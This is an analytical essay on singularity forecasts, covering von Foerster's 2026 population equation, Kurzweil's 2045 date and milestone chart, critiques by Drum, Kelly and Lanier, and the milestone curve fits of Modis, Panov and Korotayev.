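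The first half of Alexander's argument fits the population record well and explains why the growth of one quantity could break while technology continued to advance. The second half is less certain. A feedback loop produces hyperbolic growth only if it is strong enough to keep φ above 1. If each new discovery takes much more work than the last, a growing number of machine researchers might sustain only a steady, or even falling, percentage rate of progress. The old loop broke at the number of children that parents wanted, and a restored loop could also break at whichever link reaches a limit first, perhaps the supply of electricity or chips. Alexander's argument gives a reason to expect faster growth if machines can replace researchers, but no reason to expect that growth to continue to an infinite value.

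### The day itself

In November 1960, Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) was already presenting the date as the day of an actual event. Many headlines did the same in 2026, though the articles were mostly careful. Cuthbertson's *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here’s why* (2026), in The Independent, also covers economists' current worry that there will be too few births. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) cites two experts who spoke to ABC News. The economist Javier Birchenall called the projection a provocative warning, not a literal prophecy, and the demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

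Even if the population had followed the curve into the 2020s, it would have had to depart from it before 13 November 2026. An early objection in *Science*, repeated by The Week, was that the population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The formula requires faster doublings than that from about May 2025, when it gives some 120 billion people. One day before the November date, each person would have about two square metres of land, and one hour before, less than a tenth of a square metre. Von Foerster and his coauthors wrote that their great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", and by their formula that would happen while the population was still finite.

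After t*, the formula gives no population figure, because τ is negative and a negative number raised to the power 0.990 is not a real number. This follows from the expression K/τ^k alone, whatever the population does. The population had no singularity on 13 November 2026, although the equation did. For the date to be an event, the growth law would have to hold right up to it, and the law's agreement with two thousand years of population growth could not guarantee that it would hold for even ten more.

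In the 1960s, population growth went from speeding up, as it had for centuries, to slowing every decade. Johansen and Sornette would expect a large change of regime like this near t*, but it came about six decades earlier, within a few years of the paper.

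## Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as a period, and his milestone chart

The best-known date for a technological singularity, 2045, comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Unlike von Foerster, he did not get his date from an equation that goes to infinity. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". A chart in the book, "Countdown to Singularity", shows milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer following one another ever faster. It is not obvious how a period can have a date, or whether the chart has anything to do with 2045.

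### A period with a year attached

In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil said he expected machines to redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, until technical progress became too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He wrote that this point would "mark the Singularity" and set its date as 2045. He added that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing.

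Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period, so his date of 2045 could mark its start, its peak or its end.

Kurzweil's statements about when the singularity starts are inconsistent. His book divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence through the universe. In one passage, he says the singularity begins with the fifth epoch, the merger. In another, he calls it the culmination of the merger, and in the questions and answers he calls the merger "just the precursor". He wrote in 2005 that people were already in the early stages of the transition.

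Kurzweil's date of 2045 fits the start of the period better than its peak or end, because he expected progress to keep accelerating after it, until machines used nearly all the matter and energy in our part of the universe for computation. The interviewer also spoke of the "onset" of the singularity when introducing Kurzweil on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*. But smoothly accelerating growth has no natural starting point, so somebody has to choose the level of growth at which the period begins.

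In a talk a year after the book came out, Kurzweil (2006) gave 2042 as his date for the singularity, three years earlier than the date in the book. That would be a different forecast if the singularity were a sudden event, but the change hardly matters if it is a long period that starts gradually.

### Why 2045 and not the early 2030s

The level that Kurzweil chose is an amount of computing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

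1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world will then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation, which will buy 10²⁶ computations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. (This is ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each.)
4. In the early 2030s, the machines built each year will therefore match the whole of humanity.
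5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and the machines built each year will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil thought the early 2030s would not be a singularity because human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billionfold expansion. If machines with intelligence equal to all of humanity's are built every year from the early 2030s, the disruption might well come then, and the date of the billionfold expansion makes more sense as the latest possible date for it.

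The date of the singularity depends heavily on the multiple chosen. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings. Kurzweil's usual rule was that information technology doubles in power about every year, which would put the billionfold level in the 2060s. To reach it by 2045, power must double about every six months on average. He did expect the doublings to speed up, since a growing industry spends more on research. At six months per doubling, a multiple of a thousand would put the singularity in the mid-2030s, and a multiple of a trillion at about 2050.

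The argument is also based only on hardware. Kurzweil dealt with software separately, and expected scientists to learn how the brain works in time to copy its methods. Wood (2023), in *The Singularity*, objected that software breakthroughs don't follow a simple exponential curve, and that one breakthrough can lead to far more progress than expected, as deep learning did around 2012. Wood would replace the single date with a probability that the singularity will have arrived by that date.

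### What the 2024 book changes

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), still places the singularity "around 2045" but now describes it as an "event" in which people will connect their brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud, merge with AI, and expand their intelligence millions of times. The definition now rests on a change in human minds rather than the billionfold output of machines. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) notes that many futurists instead mean the moment when AI can improve and multiply by itself. The New Republic's reviewer, in *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, found the concept "somewhat hard to pin down by design" and the new book more a progress report than a sequel.

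The sequel also gives an earlier possible start date. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In 2024 he wrote that passing it will bring humanity to the fifth epoch. If the singularity begins with the fifth epoch, as he wrote in 2005, it begins in about 2029, and 2045 falls sixteen years into it.

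The forecast for 2029 has held up well. It seemed extremely optimistic for years, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched it, and later the consensus was sometimes as early as 2026. The hardware argument for 2045 has done less well. By Kurzweil's own figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the sequel as it did in 2005, which is one doubling every sixteen months. Yearly doubling over the same eighteen years would have given a factor of about 260,000, and the 2045 date depended on even faster doubling. Better algorithms may have made up the difference, and Kurzweil gives them much of the credit for recent AI. He still predicts a singularity in 2045, but he has changed what he expects to happen that year.

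### How the Countdown chart works

Each point on the "Countdown to Singularity" chart is a milestone. According to the book's source note, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis shows how many years before the present the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The personal computer, for example, is at about 30 years on the horizontal axis and 14 years on the vertical axis, because the World Wide Web followed 14 years later. The origin of life is at nearly four billion years on the horizontal axis and two billion on the vertical axis, because complex cells took two billion years to appear.

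Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them stands for a factor of ten. On a chart four metres wide with an ordinary time axis, everything since the invention of farming would fit into the last hundredth of a millimetre. Kurzweil also drew a version with an ordinary time axis, and nearly all its milestones pile up at the right-hand edge.

The points fall near a straight line because each gap is roughly the same fraction of the time before the present. The fraction is about a half at both ends of the chart: two billion years out of nearly four billion, and 14 years out of about 30. If each gap is half the time left before the present, the gaps halve at each step, as in the earlier example with q = 1/2. The limit date is then whatever date the chart takes as the present.

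That makes the chart a poor guide to whether the limit date is 2005 or 2045. If each gap were half the time remaining until 2045, the gap after a milestone 10,000 years ago would be about 5,020 years instead of 5,000, a difference too small to see on the chart. Only the last few points could show which date fits better, and those depend most on what the author counts as a milestone.

Part of the straightness also comes from how the chart is built. The gap between a milestone and the next one cannot be longer than the time from that milestone to the present, because the next one has already happened, so no point can lie above the diagonal. The chart has 22 labelled points that cover about eight factors of ten, and on average each milestone is about 40% as far back as the one before it. Any list spread this evenly over the factors of ten gives points just below the diagonal. Errors also look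 small, because an error that doubles a gap moves its point by less than a third of one factor of ten, on an axis that covers about nine.

### Drum extends the line

Kevin Drum, a political blogger who largely agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, noticed in 2005 that the last point on the chart was about thirty years old. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the month before he wrote, which implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. They were not arriving that often, so he asked what had happened, and why the singularity was forty years away when the chart implied it was imminent.

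Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, in which both axes are logarithmic. He said the plot was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. To look ahead, he wrote, one should plot the measured quantity on a logarithmic axis against time on an ordinary axis, and check that nothing will stop the growth. A straight line on such a chart represents exponential growth, which reaches "fantastic levels" but never a mathematical singularity.

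Kurzweil was right that this line can't be extended into the future, because its horizontal axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale, which never reaches zero. But Drum extended it only through thirty years that had already happened, and the weekly inventions it implied were missing, so the line had stopped matching events before the book came out. People may need time to recognise a milestone, so a few could have gone unnoticed, but hardly a year of weekly ones.

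The milestones on Kurzweil's chart also don't follow the growth rate in his book. He writes that the rate of major technical change, which he calls the "paradigm-shift rate," doubles every ten years. If the gap after the personal computer was 14 years and the rate had doubled every decade for the previous century, the gap after the telephone would have been about 14,000 years. On his chart, the computer followed the telephone within decades. The milestones can't be evidence for his forecast, because they show hyperbolic growth and the forecast assumes exponential growth.

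Kurzweil offered a different measure for looking ahead, the time a new technology takes to reach a quarter of the population. By his figures, the telephone took about half a century to reach that share of Americans, while the web took only a few years. That is roughly three doublings of speed in more than a century, whereas a doubling every decade would have given eleven. Adoption is clearly getting faster, but these figures are not enough to support a doubling every ten years.

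If the line cannot be extended, the chart doesn't count down to anything, and its title is misleading. The chart shows that the gaps between listed milestones became shorter, which could be true whether or not a singularity comes. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on computer prices and the billionfold threshold, so it would be the same without the chart.

### Kelly on a singularity that is always near

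The technology writer Kevin Kelly reprinted Drum's chart in 2006 and made the complaint more general. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, he argued that accelerating growth always seems to shoot upwards "just about now". If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. Philip Winston illustrated this with a series of curves. The first was nearly vertical thirty years ahead. When Winston extended it by ten years and rescaled the axis, the old vertical stretch looked flat and a new one appeared at the edge. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

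Kelly's argument is correct for exponential growth, because where such a curve seems to turn upwards depends on how the chart is drawn. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the "knee of the curve" was starting at about that time. In his sequel, he wrote that people entered the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. The knee moved by nearly two decades between the two books, as we would expect from Kelly's argument.

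Kelly's example of Franklin is less convincing, because it treats the milestone chart as an exponential too. Suppose the gaps between milestones halve each time and the limit date is 2000, with milestones in 1200, 1600 and 1800. On a chart drawn in 2000, each gap is half the time from its first milestone to the present. On a chart drawn in 1800, the gap after 1200 is two thirds of that time and the gap after 1600 is all of it, so the points leave the straight line as they approach 1800. Franklin could have straightened the line only by adding recent events that a modern list would omit, such as the invention of the pendulum clock. Kelly's claim about the chart therefore depends on how people choose their milestones.

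Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that discussions of infinity were "not relevant". He said the word "singularity" referred to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but an outsider has difficulty seeing further in. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that smooth growth can still bring about a special time. For example, only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years, but its later growth from 10 million to 80 million, on a curve of the same shape, changed how people lived.

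This is a good answer to Kelly. A steadily rising river reaches the top of its bank at a definite time, but you can't find that time from the record of its level alone, because it also depends on the height of the bank. Similarly, a smooth curve can cross a level that matters, but somebody has to say which level it is and why it matters.

The reply was also consistent with the 2005 book, in which growth rates stay finite and only appear "to rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people with unenhanced minds. But the book introduces the word "singularity" with a graph of 1/x going to infinity, so it is understandable that readers expect infinite growth. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of Kurzweil, also traces the name to a function that goes to infinity.

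The event horizon is a poor metaphor for a period, however, because a traveller crosses it in a moment. If the singularity is like a horizon, it should be a date, and the period should be what lies beyond it. Kurzweil also thought he could predict much of what lies beyond this horizon, including tiny robots in the bloodstream and people who change bodies in virtual reality. In 2024 he compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole instead, again as a metaphor for something that people cannot yet comprehend.

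### Lanier and the choice of milestones

The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had objected to an earlier version of the argument five years before the book. He had heard Kurzweil present a series of historical curves as a "countdown" to a singularity that, as Lanier understood it, would arrive roughly a quarter of the way into the century. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. One curve ran from the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal body plans appeared, to modern gadgets, as if these were all the same kind of thing.

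Lanier showed that other lists of milestones suggest different trends. A list that runs from Sputnik through the Apollo missions and the space shuttle to a series of failed Mars probes can make space exploration appear to be winding down. A list of moral advances can start with the American Revolution, the Civil War and women's suffrage, then speed up through civil rights, women's liberation and gay rights. According to Lanier, that trend was heading for a singularity in about 1969, and many people of his generation were depressed when it did not arrive.

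Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, told Lanier that adding more points made the trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating device from 1901 with better price-performance than one from 2001. This is a strong reply about computers, because their price and speed can be measured and no newly discovered machine from 1901 will turn out to be faster per dollar than a modern one. But it does not answer the complaint about milestones, because nobody can measure whether the wheel was a major step the way they can measure a chip's speed.

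Kurzweil's 2005 book plots fifteen lists of key events together, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The dates differ between lists, so the line becomes a thick band, but it stays roughly straight. The physicist Theodore Modis also merged such lists into 28 clusters, with a similar result. In his 2006 talk, Kurzweil pointed out that the people who made the lists were not trying to prove or disprove his point, and that most did not even mention acceleration.

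This largely answers the charge that Kurzweil chose events to fit the trend, but it does not rule out a bias that all list-makers share. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blog post about the chart, argues that people name more recent events than distant ones because they know and care more about them. The post includes a list that someone might have made in 1906, and the table adds the gaps between its events.

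| Invention | Years before 1906 | Years to the next | Gap as a share of the years before 1906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | 450 | 250 | 56% |
| Steam engine | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Railway | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Telegraph | 70 | 40 | 57% |
| Telephone | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Radio | 12 | – | – |

If 1906 is taken as the present, most of the gaps are again about half the time before it, so the points would lie near the same line as Kurzweil's. The writer joked that people had been due to transcend biology in about 1945, and that perhaps the atomic bomb was that century's singularity. He also asked why Kurzweil counted the telephone, electricity and radio as one milestone. Counted separately, they would be about fifteen years apart and would not fit the line.

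The example shows that a straight line on this kind of chart is weak evidence that the date at its end is special. Independent lists don't strengthen that evidence much, because the people who wrote them were all looking back from roughly the same present. Still, six inventions chosen to make a point prove little, and the writer accepted that technology changes faster now than it did thousands of years ago.

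### What would set the period apart

If the singularity involves no infinity, something else has to distinguish it from earlier periods of fast change. Speed alone is not enough. By Kurzweil's rule that the rate of major technical change doubles every decade, the rate rose about a thousandfold during the twentieth century and would rise only about 23-fold between 2000 and 2045. The larger increase did not produce a singularity, so the smaller one needs some further feature to count as one. Irreversibility is not enough either, since farming and printing also changed human life permanently.

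Kurzweil's best candidate for a singularity is the point at which unenhanced people can no longer follow what is happening. A factory worker can keep up with a smoothly accelerating conveyor belt until it reaches a certain speed. Similarly, if there is a fixed limit to how fast people can learn, a smoothly rising rate of progress could cross it at a fairly definite time.

But this test is not detailed enough to apply. No single person could follow all of technology in 2005, or in 1905, and specialists each followed a small part of it. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that machines already produced results beyond human understanding for some tasks, yet he still placed humanity in the fourth epoch, before the merger. The test must therefore depend on how many fields people can no longer follow, or how completely they have lost track of them, and he does not give a threshold for either.

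The merger with machines would be a clearer sign of the singularity. No earlier period, however fast, had people whose thinking took place mostly outside their skulls, and one could check whether such people existed without drawing a curve. But the merger and the fast change could happen separately. Suppose that by 2045 machines far more intelligent than people have permanently transformed the world, at a pace nobody can follow, while human brains are the same as they are today. That would be the singularity by Kurzweil's 2005 definition but not by his 2024 one.

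## Modis's 28 milestones and the dates they predicted

Much of the data in Kurzweil's milestone charts came from Theodore Modis, who used it to argue that no singularity is coming. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, merged thirteen milestone lists into one of 28 and fitted two curves to it. On one curve, infinitely many more milestones arrive by about 2021. On the other, which he preferred, milestones had already peaked in frequency and would soon become rarer. Both curves give dates for the next few milestones, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

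### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

The thirteen lists contain 302 dates. The longest, Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, has 47 events from the Big Bang to the present. Others came from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, a symposium on the history of life and the web pages of university teachers. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, sent 25 milestones without dates, and Modis added the dates. The thirteenth list was Modis's own.

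Modis sorted the dates into time buckets, which were wider for earlier dates and sized so that each held one cluster. Each cluster became a "canonical" milestone, dated at roughly the cluster's average. The table shows eleven of the 28 milestones, with dates from Modis (2024), *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. The last two columns follow from those dates.

| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next (years) | 1/gap |
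|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big Bang | 15.5 billion | 5.5 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 9 | Asteroid impact, first primates | 55 million | 26.5 million | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 15 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 | 0.000008 |
| 19 | Invention of agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 0.00012 |
| 21 | The wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.0004 |
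| 24 | Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 0.0032 |
| 25 | Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.0081 |
| 26 | Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 0.020 |
| 27 | DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.022 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

The averaging produces some odd dates. For example, it places the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs about eleven million years too late. Buckets that widen by a steady factor will also give steadily shrinking gaps from any list long enough to fill them all, and narrower buckets would have given more milestones and gaps that shrank more slowly. Modis wrote that his choice of buckets was not arbitrary, because the clusters became obvious when he plotted the dates.

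The clusters combine very different events. Milestone 27 also includes the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, which have little in common with the structure of DNA except their dates. If the transistor (1947), the structure of DNA (1953) and Sputnik (1957) counted separately, the gaps between them would be six and four years instead of 45. Splitting the cluster would therefore produce a burst of milestones in the 1950s.

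In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) admitted that the other twelve lists had heavily influenced his own list and his dates for Boyer's, and that one source was a class assignment a biology professor had posted online. He also complained that one of Kurzweil's fifteen supposedly independent lists was just the average of thirteen others. The forecasts are affected more by another weakness, which is that milestones 27 and 28 come from Modis's own list alone, since none of the other twelve has an entry for 1950 or 1995.

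### Complexity as one divided by the gap

Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world, but there is no accepted way to measure that. He quoted Kevin Kelly's question of whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac. To get around this, he defined a milestone's importance, I, as the complexity it adds, ΔC, multiplied by the length of the calm before the next milestone, ΔT.

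If all milestones are equally important, I is the same for each, and ΔC = I/ΔT. Setting I to 1 gives the last column of the table. The gap was 316 years after the Renaissance and 123 years after the Industrial Revolution, so by this measure the Industrial Revolution added about 2.6 times as much complexity.

The whole analysis depends on the assumption that the milestones are equally important. This assumption lets Modis turn a list of dates into a measure of complexity and combine a geologist's list with a historian's. If the Industrial Revolution was twice as important as the Renaissance, its added complexity should be twice as large as the table shows. Modis argued that the most important milestones must be comparable in importance. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he still defends the assumption as a simplification, though he now calls the method a heuristic.

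But things at the top of a ranking need not be nearly equal. The world's largest fortunes differ enormously, unlike the heights of its tallest mountains. Modis also cited the 80/20 rule, by which a fifth of all milestones account for four fifths of the complexity. If the same rule holds within that top fifth, a few of its milestones account for more complexity than the rest of them combined, whereas he needs them all to be nearly equal.

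The measure also contains no information beyond the dates, so a peak in added complexity means only that the gaps have stopped shrinking. According to Modis, Kurzweil objected that complexity sometimes fell while the gaps kept getting shorter, as in mass extinctions. Modis replied that new species soon appeared, and that by the next milestone the world was more complex than before the catastrophe. That may well be true, but nobody could confirm it from the gaps, because 1/ΔT would be positive even if complexity had fallen.

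Modis later changed what the numbers stand for. In 2002, 1/ΔT was the amount by which a milestone raised complexity, so a decline in it meant that complexity would keep rising, but more slowly. In 2024 he treated the same numbers as the level of complexity, which he expected to fall. He supported this by comparing it to cream in coffee, which is easy to describe before and after the two mix but hard to describe while the cream is swirling. But nothing enters or leaves an idealised cup, whereas the Earth receives energy from the Sun, as Modis partly conceded when he called the evolving world an open system. The comparison also doesn't show when complexity would peak.

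### The exponential forecast

In the exponential fit, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. Complexity is one divided by the gap, so each gap is about 0.47 times the previous one. The next table gives the forecasts of both fits, which also appear in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). The gaps in the table are one divided by the forecast complexities.

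| Milestone | Year, exponential fit | Gap to the next (years) | Year, logistic fit | Gap to the next (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 6.5 | 2033 | 45 |
| 30 | 2015 | 3.1 | 2078 | 68 |
| 31 | 2018 | 1.5 | 2146 | 124 |
| 32 | 2020 | 0.7 | 2270 | 245 |
| 33 | 2021 | 0.3 | 2515 | about 500 |

The exponential dates are easy to reproduce. Milestone 29, in 2009, has an added complexity of 0.154, so the gap after it is 1/0.154 = 6.5 years. Each later gap is 0.47 times as long as the one before, which gives 3.1 years, 1.5, 0.7 and so on. The infinite sequence of gaps adds up to 6.5/(1 − 0.47), or about 12.3 years, so the milestones converge on a limit date in 2021.

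In 2002, Modis gave a later deadline, writing that people still alive in 2026 would, on the exponential fit, have seen "all the change that can ever take place". He had counted the first gap from 2000, his "present", although the last milestone was in 1995. Correcting this moves every forecast five years earlier, so the first logistic date changes from 2038 to 2033.

The name "exponential" can mislead because added complexity grows exponentially from one milestone to the next but hyperbolically in calendar time. The growth is hyperbolic in calendar time because the interval ratio is constant and below 1. When x years remain until the limit date, added complexity is about 1.9/x.

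Modis attributed the exponential milestone trend to supporters of the singularity. This is fair to anyone who takes Kurzweil's chart as a countdown, but less fair to Kurzweil, who had ruled out extending it. Wrong dates in the table would therefore count against the limit reading of the milestones, but not against his forecast for 2045.

### The logistic forecast

The logistic curve is S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again towards a ceiling. Its rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply this way, because at first there are few rabbits to breed and later there is little grass left. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes Modis's version, in which the complexity of the universe grows and the limit is the complexity not yet discovered.

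The complexity added by each milestone then follows a bell-shaped curve. In the 2002 fit, it peaks at 0.0266 around 1990, at milestone number 27.89. The gap between milestones can therefore never be shorter than 1/0.0266, or about 38 years. After the peak the gaps lengthen, as in the table, and there is no limit date.

Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic fit and 30% for the exponential one. Each figure is the chance of getting a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the curve is true, not the probability that the curve is right. By that standard, both curves are acceptable. He wrote in 2006 that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously.

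The two curves are almost identical until the last measured gap, between 1950 and 1995. The exponential fit gives about 29 years for this gap, the logistic fit gives about 42, and the actual gap is 45. So the case for a slowdown rests largely on one gap, and both of its ends come from Modis's own list. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer as a milestone in the 1970s. If Modis had included this debatable milestone, at 1977, it would have split the gap into 27 and 18 years, close to the 29 and 14 that the exponential fit requires, and reversed the result.

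Modis also argued more generally that every real growth process follows an S-curve and only looks exponential at first. He is right that nothing grows forever, but the ceiling is very hard to predict. In 2012 he predicted that the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. Ten years later, well over half the people in those countries were online.

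The same difficulty affects the milestones. When Modis applied his method to a list of thirteen transitions by Richard Coren, the curve's midpoint was about 1860, which he called "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990. In 2006 he made a rough estimate that put the midpoint at milestone 32, around 2020, when a new milestone would arrive every six months. He thought this also agreed well with his fit, in which the gap between milestones never falls below 38 years. A world with two changes as large as the Renaissance every year would be a singularity on the span reading, even if the gaps later grew longer. A logistic curve can therefore include a period of extremely fast change, even though its total number of milestones is finite.

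Modis also concluded that the universe should end in roughly another 15 billion years, because a logistic curve is symmetrical and its midpoint would be now, about 15 billion years after the Big Bang. This conclusion comes from the choice of curve, not from evidence about the future. It also assumes that one law has applied since the Big Bang, whereas Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic development slowed down during the universe's first few billion years. Modis points out that leaving out the first two milestones barely changes the fitted curves. This answers the objection as it applies to the forecasts for this century, but not as it applies to the claim about a universal law.

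### Whether five milestones failed to appear

In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. In an update to his 2002 paper, also called *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he counted three missing milestones. In the 2024 paper, which grew out of a 2021 talk, he counted five. He concluded that there had been many small advances but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy", and that change had reached its peak.

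The exponential forecast has failed, no matter who chooses the milestones. Modis himself judged whether a milestone had appeared, and there is no agreed test of importance, so a defender of the forecast could propose the smartphone for 2009 and deep learning for 2015. But after milestone 33, all the remaining milestones, infinitely many of them, would have to arrive within about eight months. Even a generous judge could not find a change as large as the Renaissance in every week of late 2021.

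Its failure doesn't show that change has peaked. In 2021, only 26 years had passed since the 1995 milestone, and the previous gap had lasted 45 years, so the wait was too short to count as a slowdown. It fit equally well with gaps that stay the same length, or that shrink more slowly than the exponential curve requires.

Modis also gave a good reason to distrust anyone's judgement of recent events, including his own. A woman told him he should have listed Facebook, which she thought was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. He accepted that the bias towards recent events could by itself explain why his milestones crowd together. In the 2026 version of his list, social media is part of the latest milestone.

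He has since argued that this problem is small because people recognised the importance of most milestones instantly. But he dates each milestone to when society began to feel its effects, not to the original discovery, so the date will nearly always coincide with recognition. An invention of 2015 whose effects become obvious only in 2040 would be listed under 2040, and nobody in 2026 could tell that it was missing.

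### The arrival of AI

The logistic fit gives a date for the next milestone, 2033, but not its content, so almost any major event near then could count as a success. Boyer's list ended with two future milestones, in which human activities devastate the environment and then humans disappear. Modis noted that some scientists might assign these to 2033 and 2078. He more hopefully suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering for 2033, perhaps with a human mission to Mars.

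AI came earlier than that. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts its emergence in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet or the printing press, so for him language models qualify. He reduced 128 entries to a new list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. One of his main sources was a list of 25 milestones that ChatGPT wrote and he checked and edited.

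A milestone in 2023 came ten years earlier than the old logistic curve forecast. It also contradicted the curve itself, which allowed no gap shorter than about 38 years, because only 28 years had passed since the 1995 milestone. Modis fitted a new curve with a minimum gap of about 26 years, which puts the next milestone in 2050–2052 and the one after that in 2085–2092. Strangely, under this measure, AI's early arrival also raised the complexity that the Internet added in 1995 from about 1/38 to 1/28, an increase of more than a third, although nothing about the Internet in 1995 had changed.

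Modis still concludes that complexity is at its peak and about to decline. Yet the 28 years from the Internet to AI are the shortest gap on his list. No observed gap after the supposed peak is longer than the gaps before it, so the decline appears only in the extrapolated part of his curve. The peak has also moved. The same method of interpolation puts it at about 1990 in the 2002 fit and at about 2015 in the new one. Like the knee of Kurzweil's exponential curve, it has stayed close to the time of writing. Modis denies that a singularity is coming, but both of his peaks are singularities in one of the senses on Sandberg's list, the middle of an S-curve.

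The new forecast depends on how later historians divide the 2020s into milestones. If they put the AI results of 2025 and 2026 in the same cluster as the language models of 2023, as Modis did with the transistor and Sputnik, his curve would still hold. If they counted the results of 2026 as a separate milestone of equal importance, the gap would be three years, far below the new minimum of 26. Modis's method has no rule for choosing between these two groupings until the next clusters are visible.

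## The Panov and Korotayev curves, and whether list-making produces them

Modis compiled his milestones from other people's lists and his own judgement, so their pattern could be a result of his method. At almost the same time, without knowing of Modis's work, Alexander Panov compiled a list in Moscow, and the gaps in it shrink in nearly the same way. Life and society may have followed one accelerating curve for four billion years, or people looking back from the present may space out the great events in the same way regardless of what happened.

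### Panov's biospheric revolutions

Panov treats human civilisation as the latest stage of the biosphere, so he calls his milestones "biospheric revolutions". His list begins with the origin of life four billion years ago. It continues with the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, the Cambrian explosion, the ages of reptiles and mammals, the spread of apes, the first members of the human genus, stone tools and fire. Later entries include farming, cities, the first empires, printing, steam power and the information revolution of 1950.

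Panov wrote that there is "no exact method" for choosing such revolutions, and he offered the list as a hypothesis. He also thought any of the dates could safely move by up to 30% of its distance from the present.

He then fitted the sequence tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ to these dates and found α = 2.67 ± 0.15. The time left before the limit date t* shrinks by a factor of about 2.67 with each revolution, so the interval ratio q is about 0.37. The fitted limit date was 2004, give or take 15 years.

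### Korotayev's two curves

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) adopted Panov's way of plotting these lists. Kurzweil's chart shows the time from each milestone to the next. Panov plotted one divided by that time, which is the number of milestones per year and which Modis had used as a measure of added complexity. Panov's chart is a mirror image of Kurzweil's and contains the same information, but it can be compared directly with the hyperbola C/(t* − t).

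Korotayev fitted each list with a curve of the form C/x^b, where x is the number of years left until the limit date, and chose the limit date that gave the best fit. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| List | Milestones per year | Limit date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis (27 milestones, without the Big Bang) | 2.054/x^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
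| Panov (20 revolutions) | 1.886/x^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev treated the curves as simple hyperbolas because both exponents are so close to 1. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, he gives an R² of only 0.28 for an exponential curve fitted to Modis's points.

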